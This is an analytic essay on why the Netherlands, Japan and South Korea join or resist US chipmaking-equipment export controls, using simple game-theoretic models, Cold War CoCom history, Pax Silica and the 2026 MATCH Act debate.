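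There is little evidence that persuasion worked on South Korea before 2025. Yeon describes general support for keeping chip technology from China's military, and his account of Korean interests is closer to Sullivan's aim of a wide technological lead than anything Dutch or Japanese ministers said. But before Seoul had adopted any equipment controls, Washington rewarded it by letting the Korean factories in China keep their supplies. Washington later imposed American rules directly on Korean exports. The longer control list that Seoul proposed in July 2026 could be a delayed response to the offer of an exemption, though the trade ministry did not give that as a reason.

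No American negotiator cites a race to AGI in any of these accounts. The argument may have come up in private, since the intelligence report that Rutte received and the terms agreed in January 2023 are still secret. The known discussions were about Chinese military power, the American lead in technology, and who would lose sales.

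## Why a change of rationale might hold allies together or drive them apart

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their controls partly out of conviction and partly because of American pressure, so a change in the American rationale could affect allied cooperation a great deal or hardly at all. A simple model of an ally's decision makes it easier to see when the change would matter.

### When an ally has reason to join

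An ally has reason to adopt controls when:

security benefit + inducements + penalties avoided > lost sales + expected retaliation

The security benefit is the value of the harm the government thinks its own controls will prevent. Inducements are rewards for joining, such as investment or access to technology. Penalties avoided are those Washington would otherwise impose, such as the foreign direct product rule. Expected retaliation is the damage China might do, multiplied by the chance that it does so. A rationale mainly affects the security benefit, but it can also affect the losses, because some rationales call for wider controls than others.

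Suppose that only one country makes a certain machine. These figures are invented, in millions of euros a year:

| Item | Value to the government |
|---|---|
| Security benefit | 400 |
| Inducements | 100 |
| Penalties avoided (30% chance of losing 1,000) | 300 |
| Lost sales | 500 |
| Expected retaliation (20% chance of losing 1,000) | 200 |

The country joins, because 800 is more than 700. It would stay out if it faced no threat of a penalty or if it saw no security benefit. In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask whether the country joined for security or because of pressure, since it needed both reasons.

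In this example, a new rationale could change the country's decision. The country joins only if it values the security benefit at more than 300, so a slightly less convincing argument from Washington could lead it to refuse. If the expected penalty were 700 instead of 300, it would join however weak the argument was.

### When another country can backfill

Now suppose that countries A and B each earn 500 a year by selling the same machine to China. If one stops, the other can replace 80% of the missing machines. The security benefit to each country is 400 if both stop selling but only 40 if one does, because China then loses just a tenth of its supply. The other figures stay the same. Country A's net result is:

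| | B restricts sales | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts sales | 300 | −60 |
| A keeps selling | 640 | 200 |

For example, if A keeps selling while B restricts, A earns 900 from sales, gains 40 in security and expects to lose 300 in penalties, which leaves 640.

Both countries do better if they restrict together than if neither does, but each does better by selling, whatever the other decides. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a convincing rationale alone may not solve it. Washington could get the two to agree that each will restrict only if the other does, which leaves a choice between 300 if both restrict and 200 if neither does. Its joint talks with the Dutch and Japanese in January 2023 served roughly this purpose. Without such an agreement, it would have to threaten a much larger penalty. An expected penalty of just over 200 is enough to bring in the single supplier, but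 with two suppliers it has to exceed 640 to make restricting the better choice whatever the other country does.

During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used an informal group called CoCom to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. It reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones in breach of the rules. A Leningrad shipyard then used the technology to make quieter submarine propellers.

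EUV lithography resembles the one-supplier example, because only ASML makes the machines. Deposition and etching are closer to the example with two suppliers.

### Who bears the losses

Allies can share an aim and still disagree about who should pay for it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why by treating defence as a public good, which protects every member of an alliance, including those that contribute little. In the simplest version of the model, the country that values defence most pays for all of it and its smaller ally pays nothing. Figures for 14 NATO members in 1964 fit the general pattern, with larger economies tending to spend a larger share of national income on defence (rank correlation 0.49). The United States spent 9.0%, the Netherlands 4.9% and Luxembourg 1.7%.

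Slowing China's military progress is also a public good for the allies. Japan benefits whether or not Japanese firms give up sales, so the model predicts that the United States, which is the most concerned about China, will accept the largest losses. Free-riding does more damage with export controls than with defence, because a country whose firms make the sales that another country has blocked can undo most of what that country's controls achieve, whereas a NATO member that spent little did not cancel out anyone else's spending.

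The leader's losses can also help bring others in. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. Usually one state leads and uses threats or side payments to win over the rest, who have to believe that it will follow through. Martin argues that costly sanctions make a leader more credible, because backing down would damage its reputation. In her data, costlier sanctions coincided with more cooperation, but this is only a correlation, and a serious crisis could lead both the leader to accept high costs and its partners to cooperate. Still, her argument fits Suzuki's account, in which the Japanese began to take Washington seriously once it had restricted its own companies.

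### Military reasons fit the allies' existing laws

One argument for keeping a military rationale is that it should win more cooperation because it fits allies' laws more easily. Governments need legal grounds to refuse an export, and in allied countries those grounds include weapons, military use and public security. Officials there can therefore adopt a military argument from Washington almost unchanged, whereas they would have to adapt one about technological leadership or AGI.

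Allied law does focus mainly on military harm. CSIS found that allies' controls on how a buyer will use an item cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the possible exception of the EU's. Japan's list of suspicious foreign buyers has similar limits. CoCom's history also supports the argument. Its members reluctantly agreed to deny the Soviet Union military technology, but objected when the United States used the controls to punish the Soviet government for other things, such as putting a dissident on trial.

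The best reply is that the law limits the reasons ministers can give for controls more than the controls they can impose. A minister could present fear of an AGI race as a matter of public security, since a state with a decisive lead in AI would presumably have decisive weapons too. Governments also don't always use the legal powers they have. CSIS concluded that a lack of legal powers alone cannot explain why allies' controls are weaker than America's, and South Korea held back for years despite having the power to act.

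The reply is convincing in purely legal terms, but a political version of the argument still holds, because a military reason should carry more weight with a government that feels threatened. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that Japan has a territorial dispute with China, that the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese threat, and that South Korea fears being drawn into a war between China and the United States. A military rationale should therefore persuade the Japanese government more easily than the Dutch government.

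Japan and South Korea differ less in public opinion than in policy. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) found in an August 2025 survey that majorities in the United States, Japan and South Korea saw China, North Korea and Russia as threats. Yet South Korea had adopted far fewer equipment controls than Japan. A shared sense of threat may be necessary for cooperation, but it clearly isn't enough. The survey did not cover the Netherlands.

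### An AGI race would justify wider controls

If the race to AGI is decisive, anything that adds to China's computing power is dangerous, whoever buys it. Controls would then have to cover older machines, components, servicing and civilian factories. Allies would lose more sales, and Beijing would have more reason to retaliate. This could drive allies apart, but only if they did not gain enough security to make up for these losses.

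That premise is plausible because the United States would probably win the race, and allies cannot be sure that it would share the benefits. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the White House was judging partners by how they could help America win the AI race, while blocking their access to the most powerful models. Washington has also offered allies something in return through Pax Silica, a declaration on chip supply chains that it launched in December 2025. Its members include all three countries, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The paper suggests that members would get priority over ordinary customers if supplies were disrupted. But the declaration is not binding, so an ally could not rely on that priority when deciding how many sales to give up.

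The premise that an AGI race would widen the controls is harder to test, because they have widened anyway. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, describes how controls on a few critical technologies spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) says that Washington also pressed European governments to restrict parts for ASML's machines because it feared that China would build its own lithography industry. Those restrictions would affect the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

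CoCom's controls tended to widen even though their rationale was mainly military. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to tighten limits even on personal computers with ordinary commercial uses. A military rationale therefore does not guarantee narrow controls, especially when the rival's civilian and military industries are closely connected. An AGI race would probably widen controls further, but nobody knows by how much.

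Supporters of the AGI-race rationale can reply that bigger stakes also increase the security benefit. Suppose that wider controls raise the single supplier's lost sales to 900 and expected retaliation to 400, while inducements and penalties stay at 400 in total. The country then needs a security benefit above 900. Suppose also that losing an AGI race would cost it the equivalent of 500,000 a year, and that its controls would reduce China's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the race is real, this adds 5,000 a year to the security benefit of the controls.

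The decision then depends on how likely the government thinks such a race is. At 5%, the extra benefit is 250 and the total is 650, so the country stays out. At 20%, the total is 1,400, so it joins. The break-even probability is 10%. These figures are also invented, but they show why two reasonable governments could react to the same argument in opposite ways.

Olson and Zeckhauser further support the reply. They thought free-riding might disappear during all-out war or exceptional insecurity, when a country keeps up its own defence spending even as its allies spend more. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. Allies that believed they were in a decisive race might likewise accept losses they would normally refuse.

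The reply is logically sound, but the three governments would first have to be convinced that the race exists. Until then, they would mostly notice the lost sales.

### Selling AI chips while asking allies to withhold machines

Washington asks allies to give up sales of machines because China could use them to make dangerous chips. Its decision to sell China powerful AI chips, the H20 and H200, gives an ally reason to lower its own estimate of the security benefit. In the one-supplier example, a fall from 400 to below 300 is enough to keep the country out.

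The sales also weaken the signal Martin considers important, because they reduce American companies' losses. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals make planning very uncertain for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands and Japan. Park's *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) adds that reported disagreements inside the administration over the H20 cast doubt on its commitment to the controls.

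CoCom had a similar problem in the 1970s. Members could ask for permission to sell controlled items, and requests rose into the thousands a year. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did its allies. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, a sale that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

Defenders of the policy can answer that chips and machines provide different kinds of leverage. A shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power and goes out of date, while a machine can make new chips for years. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues that controlling machines matters more than controlling any one chip. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the chip sales as part of a "moving gap" policy, in which the United States sells China the previous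 generation and uses the revenue to develop the next. Such a policy needs machine controls to keep China buying chips from the United States.

This reply makes the policy consistent only if the aim is to keep a technological lead. It fits neither an AGI-race rationale nor a military one. The institute expected the first H200s in China to go mainly to military users.

Allies would also notice that under a moving-gap policy, Nvidia sells to China while ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales. The Dutch and Japanese governments might still agree, but they would have good reason to ask for compensation. Park thinks Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven losses if it wants allied controls to last.

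### With enough pressure, the rationale may not matter

The last argument holds that Washington can change its reasons freely because refusing would harm allies too much. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how such power arises. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs that everyone else depends on. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet, but the foreign direct product rule works similarly, because nearly every machine contains chips that count as American.

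If losing access to American technology would cost a country more than losing Chinese customers, the penalty alone is enough to make it join. In the one-supplier example, the country joins when the expected penalty is 1,000, even if it sees no security benefit. Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) found that joint sanctions often begin with one state coercing its own partners. The German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* argues that unilateral measures can push hesitant partners to act, and cites joint American and South Korean work on export controls.

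Once a country adopts a rule, its officials still have to investigate suspicious buyers, refuse doubtful licences and add new machines to the list, and Washington cannot see everything they do. Suppose Washington would notice lax enforcement only 30% of the time, and that lax enforcement would spare the country its lost sales and the retaliation. The penalty of 1,000 and the inducements of 100 are then worth only 330 as reasons to enforce the rule properly. The country needs a security benefit above 370 to outweigh the lost sales and retaliation, so the rationale matters again for enforcement.

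Japan's experience shows that an export control can be in force and still achieve little. In 2019 it required individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A government that had adopted controls reluctantly might not try very hard to close such a gap.

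Companies may be reluctant too. Naoi, Ito and Jinji (2026), in *How Geopolitics Shapes Policy Preferences of Firms*, surveyed 1,855 Japanese manufacturers between April and June 2025. Each firm read about a disruption to supplies of critical goods, caused by either a natural disaster or a foreign country. Firms leaned more towards diplomacy when a country was responsible, whether or not it was an ally. The researchers concluded that Japanese firms are "not flag followers". On a ten-point scale, firms also rated American policy slightly more uncertain than Chinese policy, at 7.09 against 6.90. The survey ran during tough tariff talks with Washington and did not ask about machine exports, so it gives only a hint of how toolmakers would respond to a weaker security argument.

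Pressure can also lose its effect over time. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while leaving would hurt them more than staying, and they warn that allies might defect if they thought Washington was abusing its position. European allies are well placed to do so because they control important hubs themselves, such as ASML, though replacing ASML's American components would probably take many years.

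However, an ally may enforce controls for reasons unrelated to Washington's. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that Portugal spent 7.7% of its income on defence, far more than most small NATO members, and that the forces it raised to fight independence movements in Angola could also strengthen the alliance. They concluded that an alliance can keep working even as its members become less united, if each has enough to gain for itself. South Korea's interest in slowing Chinese memory makers is a possible example of such a private gain. Private interests could sustain the controls even if the allies did not agree on their purpose, but only for machines where those interests coincide.

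### What each argument predicts for 2025 and 2026

The four arguments lead to different expectations about how allies would react to Washington's shift from military towards commercial reasons.

| Argument | What allies should do in 2025 and 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military reasons win more cooperation | Keep existing controls for their own military reasons, and resist new ones that lack a military case | They accept new controls justified by leadership or market share |
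| An AGI race widens controls and raises losses | Resist more as American demands spread to older machines and servicing | They accept wider controls and cite advances in AI |
| Chip sales destroy credibility | Cite the sales when refusing requests, and loosen existing controls after the H20 and H200 decisions | They keep or tighten controls despite the sales |
| Pressure matters more than reasons | Tighten controls after credible threats and stop when the threats fade | They refuse despite a credible threat, or act without one |

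Some of these outcomes would fit more than one argument. An ally might reject a demand for wider controls because of the likely losses or because the chip sales had made Washington less believable. How it treated its existing controls would help to show which reason applied. An ally worried only about losses would keep them and refuse the additions, while one that no longer believed the security case would also have reason to relax them.

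Poor enforcement is harder to detect because it might show up only as generous licensing or sales through foreign subsidiaries. An ally could therefore look cooperative for a year or two while its commitment was weakening.

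## The allies' response to US policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and December 2026, three US moves tested the allies' reasons for cooperating. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell AI chips to China and launched a supply-chain pact called Pax Silica. In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would require allies to adopt US equipment controls or have Washington impose them.

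The allies kept their own controls after the chip sales and joined the pact. But the Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act much harder than earlier American demands. It objects mostly to how much the act would restrict and who would decide, and very little to the reason for having controls.

### Controls after the chip sales

The allies' published rules became stricter, even though the sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China gave them an excuse to loosen their controls. A government that took the sales as evidence that the military danger was exaggerated could have shortened its list of restricted machines, or stopped adding to it.

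Japan is the clearest case of an ally restricting exports that Washington had agreed to allow. In February 2026, two months after President Trump announced sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Japan began judging AI chips by processing performance alone and requiring a licence for those that scored 6,000 or more. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, based on about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a Japanese company would need a licence to send China a similar chip. The rule cost Japanese companies little because Japan has no rival to Nvidia, but it does not suggest that Tokyo had stopped believing in the controls.

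South Korea proposed the same change for AI chips in July 2026, together with its longer list of chipmaking machines. It also had a commercial reason to welcome the American decision, because American rules kept Samsung and SK Hynix from selling newer high-bandwidth memory to China separately but allowed it to go there inside an H200.

The Netherlands kept its controls too. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, could have cited the chip sales to argue against the MATCH Act, because Washington was asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while Nvidia gained some. His reported arguments in November 2026 were instead about sovereignty and European industry. But he needed votes in Congress and so had good reason not to attack the president's chip policy, which means his arguments don't reliably show what he thought of it.

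All of this evidence concerns what the governments did, and it doesn't show what officials told Washington in private. It also covers only the published control lists, and a government that had lost faith in the controls could leave its list unchanged while granting more licences.

Some American lawmakers want to restrict the chip sales as well. Congress has been considering the MATCH Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would give lawmakers a say over exports of AI chips to China. A House committee passed the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports both bills. If both became law, American chip companies would share more of the losses, which might make Washington's requests to its allies more convincing.

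### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, the same week Trump announced the H200 sales. Its declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Members say they will reduce excessive dependence, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not binding and does not list machines that members must stop selling.

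Japan and South Korea signed at the launch. Signing did not require them to give up any exports, and it suited aims they already had. Japan's 2022 security strategy called for less dependence on particular countries, and South Korea's chip industry relies on Chinese minerals. They signed after the H200 decision, so it did not deter them, though they had presumably made up their minds before they heard about it.

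The Netherlands attended the launch but joined only in June 2026, citing economic security and the country's earnings. A caretaker government was in office in December 2025, which may explain part of the delay. The government also hoped that joining would reassure Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

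Sjoerdsma was in Washington that same month to argue against the bill. It was the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and he left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

Pax Silica is some evidence against the idea that only military reasons can win allied cooperation. All three governments accepted an arrangement that Washington presented largely in terms of supply chains and prosperity. But the evidence is weak because they gave up almost nothing, and the Dutch government may have joined partly to avoid a measure that would cost a great deal.

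### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) begins with a statement of reasons, which has no legal force. It says that applications such as AI "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power" and names five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC and Huawei, as especially important to military-civil fusion. It also says that protecting America's advantage in semiconductors is essential to national security, and it calls for a level playing field. The text therefore gives military, technological and commercial reasons, but does not mention AGI.

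The rest of the bill is a series of deadlines. The dates below assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Days after signing | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 December 2026 | Officials start asking allies to adopt matching controls |
| 60 | 1 March 2027 | Officials give Congress a list of covered machines and factories |
| 90 | 31 March 2027 | Officials brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
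| 150 | 30 May 2027 | Commerce tightens controls on American machines; officials certify whether each ally has matched them |
| Up to 240 | 28 August 2027 | Final deadline for an ally that receives the one permitted extension |

An ally can get the extension only if it is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls and if the secretaries of defence and energy agree.

The act covers a type of machine if, on the day the act became law, China and the other "countries of concern" could not make enough good ones to meet 75% of their current demand. A Chinese machine is good enough if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. For example, if these countries need 100 machines of one type a year but can make only 60 good ones, the act covers that type.

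The act also names certain machines that officials must include regardless of the result of this test, among them all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

The test is whether China could replace a machine, not whether the chips it makes have a military use. That criterion suits a government trying to preserve a technological lead. So although the act opens with military reasons, it selects machines mainly by how far ahead their makers are. Chinese firms sell hardly any lithography machines, so the test could well cover ASML's dry machines, which the Dutch have never restricted.

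Under the act, an ally has to require licences for these machines throughout China and refuse them as a matter of policy, or do something with the same practical effect. It also has to stop exports of almost any equipment to a defined group of Chinese factories, mainly those that make advanced chips or belong to named companies. The Netherlands and Japan say they decide case by case, so their present policies would not comply unless they are refusing nearly everything in practice. South Korea's planned permits would have the same problem. The act does not name the allies, but it applies to any friendly country that makes covered equipment or components, which almost certainly includes South Korea.

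The definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote advice and training, so Chinese factories could lose help with machines they bought legally years ago.

If an ally refused to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over the ally's machines and apply the American controls itself. It could do this for a machine with any American content, so the 25% threshold that kept ASML's EUV machine outside US jurisdiction in 2018 would no longer matter. Commerce could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

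The countrywide ban would exempt existing factories in China that are still owned by foreign companies. This would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, although both companies would still depend on annual US approvals. New factories would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

The definition of a restricted factory includes any facility owned by a company that has a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Taken literally, the definition could cover a Korean chipmaker's own factories if the company helped a Chinese supplier develop a machine.

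### How the House version differs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) has the same 150-day deadline and the same opening sentence about AI and military affairs. These are the main differences between the two bills as introduced, though committees may have changed some of them since.

| | U.S. Senate | U.S. House of Representatives |
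|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies named in the opening | 5 | 15, including toolmakers |
| When American controls extend to allies | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched the controls |
| Incentives for allies | Calls an agreement using "positive incentives" the best path | Asks officials to assess incentives |
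| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Senate and House versions of the MATCH Act differ in what triggers the controls. Under the Senate bill, the controls extend to an ally only after officials declare that diplomacy has failed. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight could delay that declaration, although it would miss a legal deadline. Under the House bill, delay does not help the ally, because the controls extend to it unless officials certify that everyone has complied. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* understates this difference when it describes the two versions as identical in substance and different mainly in tone.

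### The case for the act

Supporters of a countrywide ban include FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to the Washington think tank FDD. It argues that the present controls are unfair to American toolmakers, which face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, and that Beijing uses front companies to avoid restrictions on named buyers. A countrywide ban would close that loophole because sellers would no longer need to know who was behind an order.

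The gap between the allies is widest on servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. According to ChinaTalk, this work brings some allied companies as much as 25% of their income. That figure seems too high for ASML, whose entire Chinese business, including new machines, is about a fifth of its sales.

It is uncertain how much a servicing ban would achieve. The machines need constant maintenance, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect them to be unusable within a year without it. But ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, whom the factories could hire directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in ASML's machines, for example, wear out and come from the ASML subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company might be able to supply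 substitutes. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese factories would not stop suddenly, but that losing ASML's machines altogether could set back advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

The act's supporters talk more about leadership than its text does:

- **FDD Action** wants to deny China the equipment it needs "to contest American AI leadership from 2027 onward".
- **The Institute for Progress**, another Washington think tank, says the act would preserve America's lead in AI over the long term, according to Manufacturing Dive.
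- **FDD** put the "AI race" in the title of its briefing, FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).
- **Pete Ricketts**, the Republican senator who introduced the Senate bill, says that keeping the machines out of China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

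None of these arguments refers to AGI or to a point after which the loser could not catch up, so they belong under the technological-lead rationale. ChinaTalk treats the whole act the same way, arguing that a reader's view of it should depend on whether having the largest possible lead over China is critical to national security.

### What ASML could lose

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, nearly a quarter of its 2025 sales of about $38.2 billion. According to Darroch, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in anticipation of the act. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the most that ASML could lose and the second comes from a forecast for 2028 alone.

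ASML also argues that the act would defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster, Stanciuc reports. Dutch MPs similarly warned Congress in a letter that Washington might undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

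ASML's argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for some machines than for others. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced factories need, so a ban on foreign ones would give Chinese toolmakers new customers almost immediately. Chinese firms are much further behind in lithography, so the argument is stronger for Tokyo Electron's products than for ASML's own. Chinese factories have also been trying to replace foreign machines for years under the existing controls, and it is difficult to know how much harder they would try under stricter ones.

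### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government was fairly restrained at first. An MP asked about the bill on 10 April 2026, and Sjoerdsma replied a month later that the cabinet was concerned about the bill's reach beyond the United States, but that members of Congress had to form their own opinion (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). In June, Sjoerdsma took his concerns to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and to US lawmakers, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

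By November the tone was quite different. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. He said that if Congress adopted it, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He also used an economic-security argument against Washington, saying that Europe could not fall behind in semiconductors if it wanted to succeed in AI.

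The Dutch government also looked for allies. Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France and was prepared to consider European countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Bloomberg and Reuters. Ten Dutch MPs proposed a motion asking the Commission to publicly reject the MATCH Act's extraterritorial parts. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the plan "extremely unwise" while standing beside President Macron in Paris on 2 December (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

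Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected that allies must agree on export controls through consultation and should not impose them on one another, IO+ reports.

The main change between April and November was that the bill became more likely to pass. Sjoerdsma told MPs that attaching it to the annual defence bill had made its adoption much more likely, and that his main priority was to get it removed, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The reasons for the act had been public since April, so if they had caused the strong Dutch reaction, it should have come sooner.

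The European position has a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would end the same way. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and they have already accepted that American rules can apply to their companies' machines in third countries. The pipeline also mattered to Europe's energy security, while a ban on machine sales mostly threatens particular companies.

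The last point is the weakest. ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands and one of the few technology firms the rest of the world cannot do without. Sjoerdsma presents the dispute as a matter of national security as well as income. The Dutch reaction in November and December was stronger than one would expect if, as ChinaTalk also thought, the act were a small matter compared with other transatlantic disputes.

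### Japan and South Korea under the act

Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could all lose sales in China, and Tokyo Electron has depended even more on Chinese customers than ASML has. It also faces stronger Chinese competitors than ASML does, so it might not win the business back if the controls later ended. But Japan has a more immediate military reason than the Netherlands to want the controls to work. It also has more to fear from a dispute with Washington while Beijing is already putting pressure on Japanese companies.

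South Korea's interests are more mixed. The act would hurt the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, while its exception for foreign-owned factories would spare Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants. Korean toolmakers would lose some Chinese sales, but the American rule of December 2024 already restricts many of those sales. South Korea might therefore lose less from the act, and gain more, than the Netherlands or Japan.

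Its trade ministry proposed the longer equipment list in July 2026, the same month senators moved to put the MATCH Act in the defence bill. The ministry may have proposed it to pre-empt the act, but it gave a different reason, and officials had probably been preparing such a detailed list for some time.

The act's text is better evidence of Japan's and South Korea's interests than of their official positions. Given its interests, Japan might oppose the act privately and leave public opposition to the Dutch. South Korea might want the act to pass but avoid saying so because Beijing denounced the package of chip bills in July, as Chow reported.

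### Where the bill stood on 8 December 2026

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December, and it was uncertain whether the final defence bill would include it. Senators agreed in July to add it to their version of the bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and a bill to track chips abroad, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final text, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

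Darroch wrote on 7 December that Congress was due to vote on the bill later that month. A day later, IO+ reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Both reports can be right, because Congress intends to finish the defence bill before the end of the year but the negotiators can still take the MATCH Act out of it. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

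If the act is postponed beyond the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

The White House had not taken a public position on the chip bills by mid-July. When the EU complained, the administration replied that Congress was behind the measure, according to a senior European official cited by 葉. That may be true, since the administration had not substantially updated the equipment controls since taking office. But ChinaTalk points out that an administration negotiating with Beijing can blame Congress for a restriction it is happy to have. It could give the Dutch government the same explanation.

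### Rationale, scope or control

The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act does not fit well with the idea that allies resist when Washington's reasons become less military. The Act's military rationale is more explicit than that of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but the Dutch rejected it. In his reported objections, Sjoerdsma does not deny that Chinese chips could help China's army. Suspicion that the military rationale hides a commercial complaint does not easily explain the rejection either, because Dutch MPs have suspected American commercial motives since 2022 and their government continued to add controls for two more years.

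Sjoerdsma has talked mostly about who decides on exports. In December he said, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," which has been the position of Dutch ministers since 2022. He added that companies "decide for themselves" where they export, but that is not really true under Dutch law, because ASML needs a licence for many of its machines.

The scope of the act matters to the Dutch as well as the way Washington would impose it. If they objected only to having Washington overrule them, they could adopt the same controls under their own law, much as they did with the older immersion machines in 2024. They have not offered to do so, most likely because the act requires far more: refusals instead of case-by-case decisions, an end to most servicing, and limits on machines that make ordinary chips for cars and household goods.

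The US threat to impose the controls anyway may also weaken the allies' reason to agree to them. If the United States is certain to act, ASML loses the Chinese sales whether or not the Dutch government agrees. Agreeing would spare the Dutch government an argument with the United States, but China would blame it more. A government that fully accepted the military case for the controls might still prefer to be overruled. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence that it doubts that case than a refusal in 2023 would have been.

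Other events make the test harder to interpret, because the Dutch government might have been annoyed enough by them to resist even a much milder bill. European governments were already preparing for new American tariffs when the dispute peaked in November, according to 葉. ChinaTalk lists further grievances, including American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, and the loss of access to Fable, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

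In November, reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not given her sensitive information. According to Stanciuc, the bill gained support in Washington after the reports. Sjoerdsma had said in November that his talks with the Americans were going well. Darroch writes that, after the scandal, people renewed calls to keep chip technology from China. Pressure on the Netherlands therefore grew, although the affair did not involve chipmaking machines or Dutch conduct and added no new argument about the danger of selling the machines.

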